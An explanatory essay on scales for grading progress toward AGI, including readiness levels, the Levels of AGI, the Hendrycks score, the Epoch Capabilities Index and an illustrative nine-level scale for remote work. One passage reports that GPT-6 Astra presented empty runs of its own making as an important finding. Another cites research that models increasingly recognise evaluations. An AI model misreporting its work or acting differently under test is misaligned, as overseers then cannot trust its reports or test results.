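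The steep drop on the chart in the 2020 report suggested a long wait, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also wrote that heavy investment might be raising the level quickly. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues updated the grades in *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies* (2022) and added new technologies, including natural language generation, but they still considered high levels out of reach for more general capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

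The right-hand end of a chart shows only the most general version that its makers thought to include, and here that version also turned out to be too modest. In the 2020 report, even that assistant was not expected to reason in complex ways or make sophisticated decisions, which were left to other technologies. Current models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

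### Grading by language model

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so Vasquez and colleagues built RAIL, a classifier that assigns a readiness level from a written description. It uses a nine-level scale that combines the two schemes above with a third, which covers matters such as the quality and legality of the data.

RAIL gives the same language model several separate jobs. In one, the model finds the most realistic conditions in which the developers have shown their system working, and proposes a level. In six others, it looks for stated problems with the task's definition, access to data, data quality, legality, expert knowledge or the algorithm. Each can limit the level to 6 or 4, depending on how serious the problem is. An ordinary program then calculates

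level = the lowest of the proposed level, the six limits, and 7 if a regulated product has no stated certification

A final review by the model can lower this result but can't raise it. RAIL thus applies the weakest-link rule to the different kinds of evidence for one technology.

Vasquez and colleagues tested RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses from one institution. They compared RAIL with the same model answering in a single step under three sets of definitions.

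| Definitions | Method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mankins, 1995 | Single step | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020 | Single step | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Combined scale | Single step | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| Combined scale | RAIL | 4.5 | 3–5 |

The model's accuracy is unknown because no experts had graded the theses. Vasquez and colleagues plausibly argue that an average level of 6.2 is too high for student research. The model gave level 7 to one thesis whose real-world test consisted of reconstructing a single object with a stereo camera.

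The comparison does show how much the definitions matter. When the same model graded the same theses, switching from Mankins's definitions to the 2020 ones changed the grade by 1.5 levels on average, and by three levels for two theses. Human assessors might respond differently.

RAIL's grades cover too narrow a range to show whether it can distinguish mature technology from immature. A program that always gave level 5 would match RAIL on six of the ten theses and come within one level on nine. The test used one model, run once on each thesis, and another language model had already summarized the experiments. RAIL took about 131 seconds per thesis, compared with 22 for a single step.

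RAIL has a more basic weakness in how it treats missing information. Apart from the rule about certification, its limits apply only when a writer reports a problem. It limited a thesis on detecting tomatoes to level 4 because the student wrote that the test data were unbalanced. If the student had never checked, the limit would not have applied. NASA's assessors instead keep a technology at a lower level until its developers produce the evidence for a higher one.

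Vasquez and colleagues report that Betancourt and colleagues tested an earlier program, a language-model assistant, by comparing the ordinary readiness levels it gave eight prototypes with experts' grades. The assistant matched the experts on four prototypes, was one level off on three, and was off by more than one level on the last. That is encouraging for a first estimate, but eight prototypes are very few.

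### A defined product for a defined use

These schemes work best when someone has specified the product and its use. The brain-tissue model is fairly easy to grade because its card lists the tissue, the sensor, the cancers and the need for an expert. An assessor can check each item and notice when one changes. There is no such list for "medical AI" or for an assistant meant to help with anything. This is one reason other scales measure a system's general ability.

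People also have to trust the product to the right degree. Hobbs and colleagues therefore pair readiness with trust on a two-dimensional scale. They cite a pilot who thought pilots would probably switch off an automated system after a single mistake. Too much trust is also dangerous, because people may rely on a system in conditions it wasn't designed for.

A high readiness level for a narrow product is weak evidence about the readiness of a general one. The narrow product's success can help, since sales of robot vacuums created companies and customers with an interest in better robots. But according to Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, manufacturers in 2020 were competing by adding video calls and voice assistants to their vacuums, not by teaching them to pick things up.

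## Scales proposed for progress toward AGI

Nobody can write a full specification for AGI, because people expect it to handle almost any mental task, including ones they haven't thought of yet. Most proposals for measuring progress toward AGI are therefore capability scales, which grade what existing AI systems can do rather than how far engineers have demonstrated a planned technology.

### Levels of AGI

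*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, such as adults who are fluent and literate in English for a task in English writing. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. The group worked at Google DeepMind and included Shane Legg, who helped popularize the term AGI.

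| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks for pay |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
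| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the best language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, such as mathematics and getting facts right, so the models were at level 1 overall.

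AGI's position on this scale depends on how it is defined. Morris and colleagues think level 2 best matches most earlier definitions. But they place OpenAI's charter definition, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, at level 4. So in 2023 the leading models were one level short of AGI by most earlier definitions and three levels short by OpenAI's.

A separate scale for autonomy runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people can still choose less of it. A school, for example, might ban even very capable AI from an exam. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become practical only with Virtuoso AGI or better. AI agents in the everyday sense are now common, but the paper's definition is stricter and covers only systems that can do what people intend without constant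 oversight and consult them when appropriate.

The main objection to the levels is that nobody can apply them precisely, because Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks that count or say how many of them a system has to pass. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a system reaches the 90th percentile on 80 of them but does no better than an unskilled person on the other 20. The system is an Expert AGI, at level 3, if the pass mark is 75% of the tasks, but it is at level 1 if the pass mark is 90%.

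They acknowledge this gap and call the right pass mark an open research question, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They left the benchmark for later because they thought it needed contributions from many organizations and disciplines. It would also have to be a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. In the meantime, showing that a system has not reached a level is easier than showing that it has, because a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

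### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a five-stage scale of its own:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation
2. Reasoners, which can solve problems about as well as a highly educated person
3. Agents, which can take actions for a user
4. Innovators, which can help with inventions
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization

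OpenAI's leaders told employees that the company was at stage 1 and close to stage 2. In September 2024 it released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Chief executive Sam Altman later said the company had reached stage 2.

OpenAI's stages are easy to explain and match the kinds of product a company might sell. But they are only short labels, and OpenAI grades its own systems. The stages also describe different kinds of work rather than increasing amounts of one ability, so systems may not reach them in order. A model might help a scientist with an invention before it can reliably book a trip. OpenAI called the scale a work in progress when it introduced it.

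### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems against this definition as a percentage, using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of data on which mental abilities tend to go together. The score covers ten domains, each worth 10 points.

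| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Long-term memory storage means learning new things from experience and keeping them. Retrieval includes not making up facts, and both models scored zero on that part. On speed, both got full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic but zero on seven other tests, such as reaction time.

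The definition describes tasks with examples rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, so two graders may arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to an automatic benchmark because a system can do well on a particular set of questions without mastering the ability they test.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits this definition with fixing its domains in advance, so a system can't qualify by excelling in only a few favorable ones. The paper also finds the definition ambiguous because it leaves out the ability to act independently but doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted.

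A score of 100% is also a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone who has mastered all the tested abilities, not a typical college graduate.

### Why 57% is not 57% of the way

The total depends on how the researchers divided intelligence into domains. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. If those three were merged into one domain and the resulting eight domains were weighted equally, GPT-5 would score 47%. If the three memory domains were merged instead, it would score 65%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

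The missing points also differ in difficulty. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) sorts the remaining work into ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott think ordinary work will probably be enough for vision, hearing, speed, reasoning, working memory and memory retrieval, which account for 32 of GPT-5's 43 missing points. Long-term memory storage accounts for another 10, and they think it needs a standard breakthrough. Those 10 points could easily take longer than the other 32.

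This is much like Mankins's degree of difficulty and has the same weakness, since the categories depend on expert judgment. For example, Khoja and Hiscott class an intuitive grasp of how the physical world behaves as probably requiring ordinary work, although the best models at the time did only slightly better than chance at telling whether a video was physically plausible. They mention that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks it may need more fundamental advances.

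The score is no better as a measure of the time left until AGI. It rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a straight line through the two totals reaches 100% in early 2029. But a third of the gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, and a model can gain those points only once. Long-term memory storage did not improve, so a straight line through its two scores never reaches the full 10 points.

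Khoja forecasts a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. To pass 95%, a model needs more than half the points in every domain, including memory storage. The forecast therefore depends mostly on when the breakthrough in memory storage comes, which can't be predicted from the current score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets strengths hide a complete failure. Fourati uses a family of averages instead:

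average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores as percentages, and p controls how far a strong domain can make up for a weak one. If p is 1, the formula gives the plain average. As p falls, the weakest scores count for more, and at 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product. Fourati applies the formula for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

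The objection is sound, but the new figure is no better as a measure of distance. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing its zero for memory storage with 1% would give about 39%, although 1% is hardly different from zero. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, but the match may be a coincidence, because the share of puzzles solved is a different quantity from the share of the way to AGI.

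Hendrycks and colleagues had already given much the same warning. They compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, and say that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Under NASA's weakest-link rule, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, which is a fair warning about memory but would not reflect any of the progress between them.

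Newer scores would help show whether the total rises steadily, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results for only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Testing AI systems and people on the same tasks

A score given as a percentage of human ability means more if people have taken the same tests. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier efforts, including the ten-domain score, lack robust comparisons with people and leave out parts of human thinking. Their group, also at Google DeepMind, includes Morris and Legg. They propose a method for testing systems and do not update the placements from 2023.

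One proposal divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

Testers would assess a system in three stages:

1. They give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks stay private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent group checks both the tasks and the results.
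2. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of adults who represent the population and have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, they calculate what share of the people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system below the median person in any faculty would struggle with at least some real work. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many settings.

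If the ten faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them (0.5¹⁰). The real share is higher, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but most people would still be below the median in at least one. A system could therefore be more useful than many workers before it passes the median in every faculty.

The framework also treats tools differently from the ten-domain score. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use and outsiders often can't separate its parts. Hendrycks and colleagues call some of the same aids "capability contortions" that hide a weakness, such as searching a database for facts the model can't reliably recall. A model that keeps notes in a file might therefore do well on memory under the first approach and badly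 under the second. Neither view is obviously wrong, since an employee with a notebook can do many jobs but would struggle if they could remember nothing without it.

Human faculties may be a poor guide to machines. Burnell and colleagues concede that some probably don't matter for AI, and that AI systems may have abilities people lack. They call their list of faculties a starting point and add that these tests can't replace trying a system in the job it is meant to do.

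Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems. They could not rely on existing tests to assess real systems, because many good tests are public and the tests leave large gaps in areas such as learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the blog post that introduced the framework, announced a $200,000 competition to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps. Entries closed in April 2026, and the organizers planned to announce the winners on June 1.

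### An index with no end point

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) summarizes a model's results on many benchmarks in one number. The research group Epoch AI publishes it, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The method was designed to track progress over several years, which a single benchmark can rarely do because early models score near zero on it and the best models soon all score near 100%.

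Their solution comes from educational testing, where examiners can compare students who took different exams if enough other students took both. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit the results across all models and benchmarks together, without using the models' release dates or how much computing power went into them.

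The data have many gaps. The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% is weak evidence of how far the model's ability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty.

The numbers are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other scores follow from those. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only comparisons between models have meaning, and there is no maximum. In theory, a ten-point gain is the same improvement anywhere on the scale, unlike a step between readiness levels.

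Equal steps in the index still don't mean equal steps in anything else. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the puzzle test, but about 35 on WeirdML, a test of unusual programming problems. At the recent rate of progress, that would take about 11 months for ARC-AGI and about two and a half years for WeirdML.

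| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Among earlier models and others without step-by-step reasoning, it rose by about 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, of November 11, 2026. Scores can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new results, so small differences between figures from different months mean little.

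### Objections to a single number

Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. For instance, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. But they argue that the simplification works well in practice. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for about 81% of the variation on average. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) offers further support. Across 118 model versions, it reports a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and a measure based on different benchmarks.

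Agreement between two sets of benchmarks doesn't show that either one predicts useful work. Ho and colleagues accept that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only part of what people do for a living. Companies can also train their models to do well on particular tests, or publish only their best results. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of selective publication. It acknowledges that the index may still overrate models whose developers optimize for benchmarks.

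For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI also gave six models real tasks from its staff. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Epoch is only one employer, and its research work is demanding, but the result shows that a record ECI score doesn't mean a model can replace Epoch's staff.

No ECI score corresponds to AGI either. Choosing one would require placing people on the scale, and people have a different mix of strengths from models. Most adults find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions almost impossible, while many models are the other way round. No single score could therefore fit an average person's results on both.

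### The index as a forecast

The ECI is the only one of these scales with a record of numerical predictions that anyone can check. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as of September 2024 in a straight line to test how well it would have predicted the following year. The forecast was slightly too low because reasoning models then sped up progress. The researchers had deliberately chosen the worst possible date for the test, so the small error is fairly encouraging.

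Epoch AI used data from September 1, 2026 to extend its trend line to the end of the year. The trend value was about 168 on the day in November when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174 for a new record-holder. The model scored 174, at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend.

One high score is weak evidence that progress has sped up again, since about one in twenty scores should fall above the range even if the trend is unchanged. False detections are also common. When Ho and colleagues ran their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it found one 38% of the time on average.

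They extended their trend to October 2028 and projected a gain about twice as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5. It is hard to say what a model with that score could do, but one way to interpret it is through time horizons, a measure from the research group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months. But the forecast then depends on two trends continuing instead of one, and it still gives no date for AGI.

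| Scale | What it measures | End point | Tested as a forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Performance against skilled adults, over a narrow or wide range of tasks | Level 5, better than everyone; most definitions put AGI at level 2 | No known test |
| OpenAI's stages | The kind of work AI can do | Stage 5, the work of an organization | No known test |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Points for ten human mental abilities | 100%, a highly proficient, well-educated adult | No; Khoja's forecast runs to 2030 |
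| DeepMind's cognitive framework | The share of people a system outperforms in each of ten faculties | No fixed pass mark | No known test |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Overall performance on benchmarks | None | Yes, but only for its own future values |

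## Whether progress toward AGI can be graded by readiness

Anyone who wants to give AGI a readiness level, instead of scoring existing AI systems, has to treat it as a planned product. The history of readiness levels suggests that a level is informative under five conditions:

- People agree on what the product is for.
- Engineers can list the parts it needs.
- They can test it in conditions that represent real use.
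- Outsiders can check the evidence.
- Passing one step doesn't change how hard the later steps are.

Apollo met these conditions fairly well, although NASA had to revise its list of parts when it chose to dock in lunar orbit.

### An agreed purpose

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the newsletter Latent Space reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI was here. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which has a higher ECI score, but Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged it only "almost" AGI. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. That definition excludes physical work and most whole jobs. Brockman and Mollick may agree about what both models can do but mean different things by AGI.

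AGI has no agreed definition, but an assessor can choose one and grade against it. NASA does much the same when it grades an instrument separately for Earth orbit and for Venus. But a space mission's customer decides what the instrument must do. Nobody has that role for AGI, so a company can pick a definition that its latest model already meets.

AI models are also products in wide use. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra filling out online forms, updating customer records and organizing calendars. In a July 2026 survey of US workers by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said AI now handles all or nearly all of some task they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analyzing data, which 7.1% of workers mentioned.

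A model may be at level 9 for tasks like these and still have no grade for others. When Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would need only 20 minutes of his time a month, it produced a plausible plan, but he stopped before finding out whether it could run the business.

### A list of necessary parts

Two groups of researchers, publishing within five months of each other, produced different lists of the abilities that make up general intelligence. Both lists include memory, reasoning and perception. Burnell and colleagues also list attention, metacognition, executive functions and social cognition, which Hendrycks and colleagues don't treat as separate domains. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of their ten domains, but Burnell and colleagues omit it because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Burnell and colleagues also leave out a system's propensities, such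 as its tendency to take risks, although an employer would want to know about them.

Listing every task is hard even for one kind of job. Epoch AI tried to do this for AI research at a leading company. The first version of its list has more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI can already do it, and Epoch asks readers to point out any it missed.

Such lists do overlap a good deal, and an engineer's list of Apollo's parts in May 1961 would also have been wrong in places. But Apollo's engineers could check their list against physics. If they had left out an engine for taking off from the Moon, they could have found the omission with a simple calculation. Researchers have no comparable theory of which abilities add up to general intelligence.

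### Tests that represent real use

In one way, office work is easier to test than spaceflight. A tester can give a model the same files, software and instructions that an employee would have, whereas engineers on the ground can't reproduce weightlessness and vacuum together for long.

Most AI tests are much less realistic than that. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. Work that passes a test can also be too poor to use in practice. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

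Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) found in *Measuring alignment eval tells* that recent models are getting better at telling tests of their behavior from tests of their abilities, often because something in the test looks fake. This makes test results weaker evidence of what models do in real use.

Testers are building more realistic tasks, so this condition is partly met and may become easier to meet. But a job that lasts for months is expensive to imitate in a test, and models may improve before the test is over. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

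### Evidence that outsiders can check

Anyone can test a public AI model, unlike a spacecraft. Epoch AI doesn't need permission from OpenAI or Anthropic to test whether their models can do Epoch's own work. For released products, the evidence is better than what GAO usually had when it reviewed NASA's projects.

The public evidence is much worse for unreleased models and the research behind them. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic and spent months studying how much AI was speeding up research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

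In November 2026 OpenAI released the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan says companies rarely share this kind of data.

Outsiders still can't do much to check OpenAI's result, because the company measured loss on its own private code, whereas NASA's independent panels can ask to see the test report. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on the data a company uses and on how its models divide text into pieces, so one company's figures can't be compared directly with another's.

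### Later steps that don't change

AI differs from most technologies because it can do part of the research that leads to the next version. A successful test of Apollo's heat shield, by contrast, didn't make the lander easier to build. If AI speeds up its own research enough, the later steps will take less time than we would expect from the earlier ones.

Some recent data fit this. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's figures for 13 models the company has trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. A year of progress at the new rate would have taken about seven years at the old one.

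Anthropic's safety policy defines progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She adds that if each speedup leads to another, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

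Much depends on that "if". Suppose, for example, that five steps remain and each would take two years at the old speed.

| Assumption | Total time |
|---|---|
| Research continues at the old speed | 10 years |
| Research doubles in speed once, at the start | 5 years |
| Research doubles in speed after every step | 3.9 years |
| Research doubles in speed after every step, but each step also needs twice as much work as the last | 10 years |

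In the last case, AI greatly accelerates research, but the steps come no faster than before. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both how much research is speeding up and how much harder the remaining problems are.

Several people doubt that AI caused the recent acceleration. The LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up its first stage of training, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The writer doesn't claim to know this is right, but thinks METR should have considered it.

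*nostalgebraist's Shortform* finds from ECI scores that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup. Both companies may have sped up when they began large-scale training of models to reason, in which case the gain happens once and doesn't compound.

Computing power is a third possible cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

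rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

where labor includes work by both people and AI. Doubling labor alone speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.46, and it would take 3.5 times the labor to double it. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that after accounting for this, AI's share is less than half. The division is partly a matter of bookkeeping, though, because on this argument AI is the reason for buying the extra computing power.

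Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss doesn't cover. The sharp change in 2026 appears in the loss data but not in the ECI. METR researchers suspect this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, though they call it only a hypothesis (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Even the acceleration of 2024 didn't appear on WeirdML, the test of unusual programming problems, according to Epoch AI.

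AI probably shortens some of the remaining steps, but nobody knows by how much, or what each step will bring. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of training loss. An assessor can still record which readiness levels AI has passed, but the time it took to pass them is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

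### A nine-level scale for remote office work

An assessor can still choose a definition of AGI and assess progress against it using the available evidence. The scale below is an original illustration, not an established standard. It defines AGI as a single AI system that can do any job a person can do entirely through a computer.

| Level | What developers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | A machine can learn many kinds of mental task by one general method |
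| 2 | They have specified the jobs, the standard of work and the amount of supervision |
| 3 | A system does separate steps of office work, such as summarizing a document, in controlled tests |
| 4 | One system completes whole, clearly specified tasks from several occupations in controlled tests |
| 5 | It completes whole tasks from real jobs, with the original files and tools and sometimes vague instructions |
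| 6 | It does a complete job for a month in a realistic simulated workplace, in each of many occupations |
| 7 | It holds real posts in several occupations on trial for months |
| 8 | The finished system passes trials in occupations that outsiders pick at random from all remote jobs |
| 9 | Employers have relied on it for at least a year in every kind of remote job |

From level 3 upward, work counts as successful only if a competent manager would accept it without corrections. The system has to succeed about as often as a competent employee, with no more supervision than an employee receives.

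AI models passed level 3 some time ago, and level 4 is a reasonable grade for late 2026. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch AI partly automated that step. But GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and an assessor who thought an employee would do much better might assign only level 3.

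Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, and the results are directly relevant to level 5. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In October the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and a score of 100% would have meant Epoch could hand over the task. Hong found that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in November.

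Some of the failures were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even though it was given many examples of Epoch's style.

Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. The score also leaves out some successes, since Epoch dropped the basic chart task from the test once AI could do it. If tasks are removed as AI takes them over, the test will cover less of what Epoch's staff used to do.

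### Where careful graders would differ

Careful graders could disagree about the level. One might stop at level 4 because no model met Epoch's standard. Another might give level 5, arguing that Epoch is a demanding employer and that many workers already leave whole tasks to AI.

They could also disagree about which jobs to test. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, built a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say they left out government and real estate to focus on the fields where the best models will matter most. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy. Their choice makes sense for tracking the most valuable uses of AI, but a system that can do *any* remote job must also be able to handle government paperwork.

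Supervision is harder to grade. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable's website covered 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, the next was childish, and some of the readings of poems ignored what Auden had written about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, though only after Mollick pointed it out. A grader who expects managers to give feedback might pass this work, while one who expects an expert to catch such problems unprompted would fail it.

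Results from a simulated workplace give some support for a generous grade. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour workdays. The next best model completed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

This is still well short of level 6. If each day's result were independent, Fable would complete a five-day week without a failed day only about 16% of the time (0.696⁵), and a month of 20 working days less than once in 1,000 tries. Human employees fail on some days too, so a fair grade would require people to take the same test.

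Progress toward level 5 has probably been quick. In late 2025, according to Scale AI, the best agent completed only 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to an acceptable standard. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were too poor for a client and 35.7% were incomplete or had unusable files. The 2.5% and Epoch's 65% can't be used to calculate a rate of progress, because Epoch used different tasks and measured the average share of requirements met, not the share of whole projects completed.

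### Adding physical work

If the definition also covers manual jobs, the system needs to control a robot that can repair a boiler or pick fruit. Under the weakest-link rule, its overall grade is the lower of its grades for office and manual work. Robots can do many separate manual tasks in controlled conditions, which is enough for level 3, but nobody seems to have shown one system completing whole tasks across a wide range of manual jobs as well as a competent worker. The broader definition would therefore lower the grade from 4 or 5 to about 3 without any change in the models' abilities.

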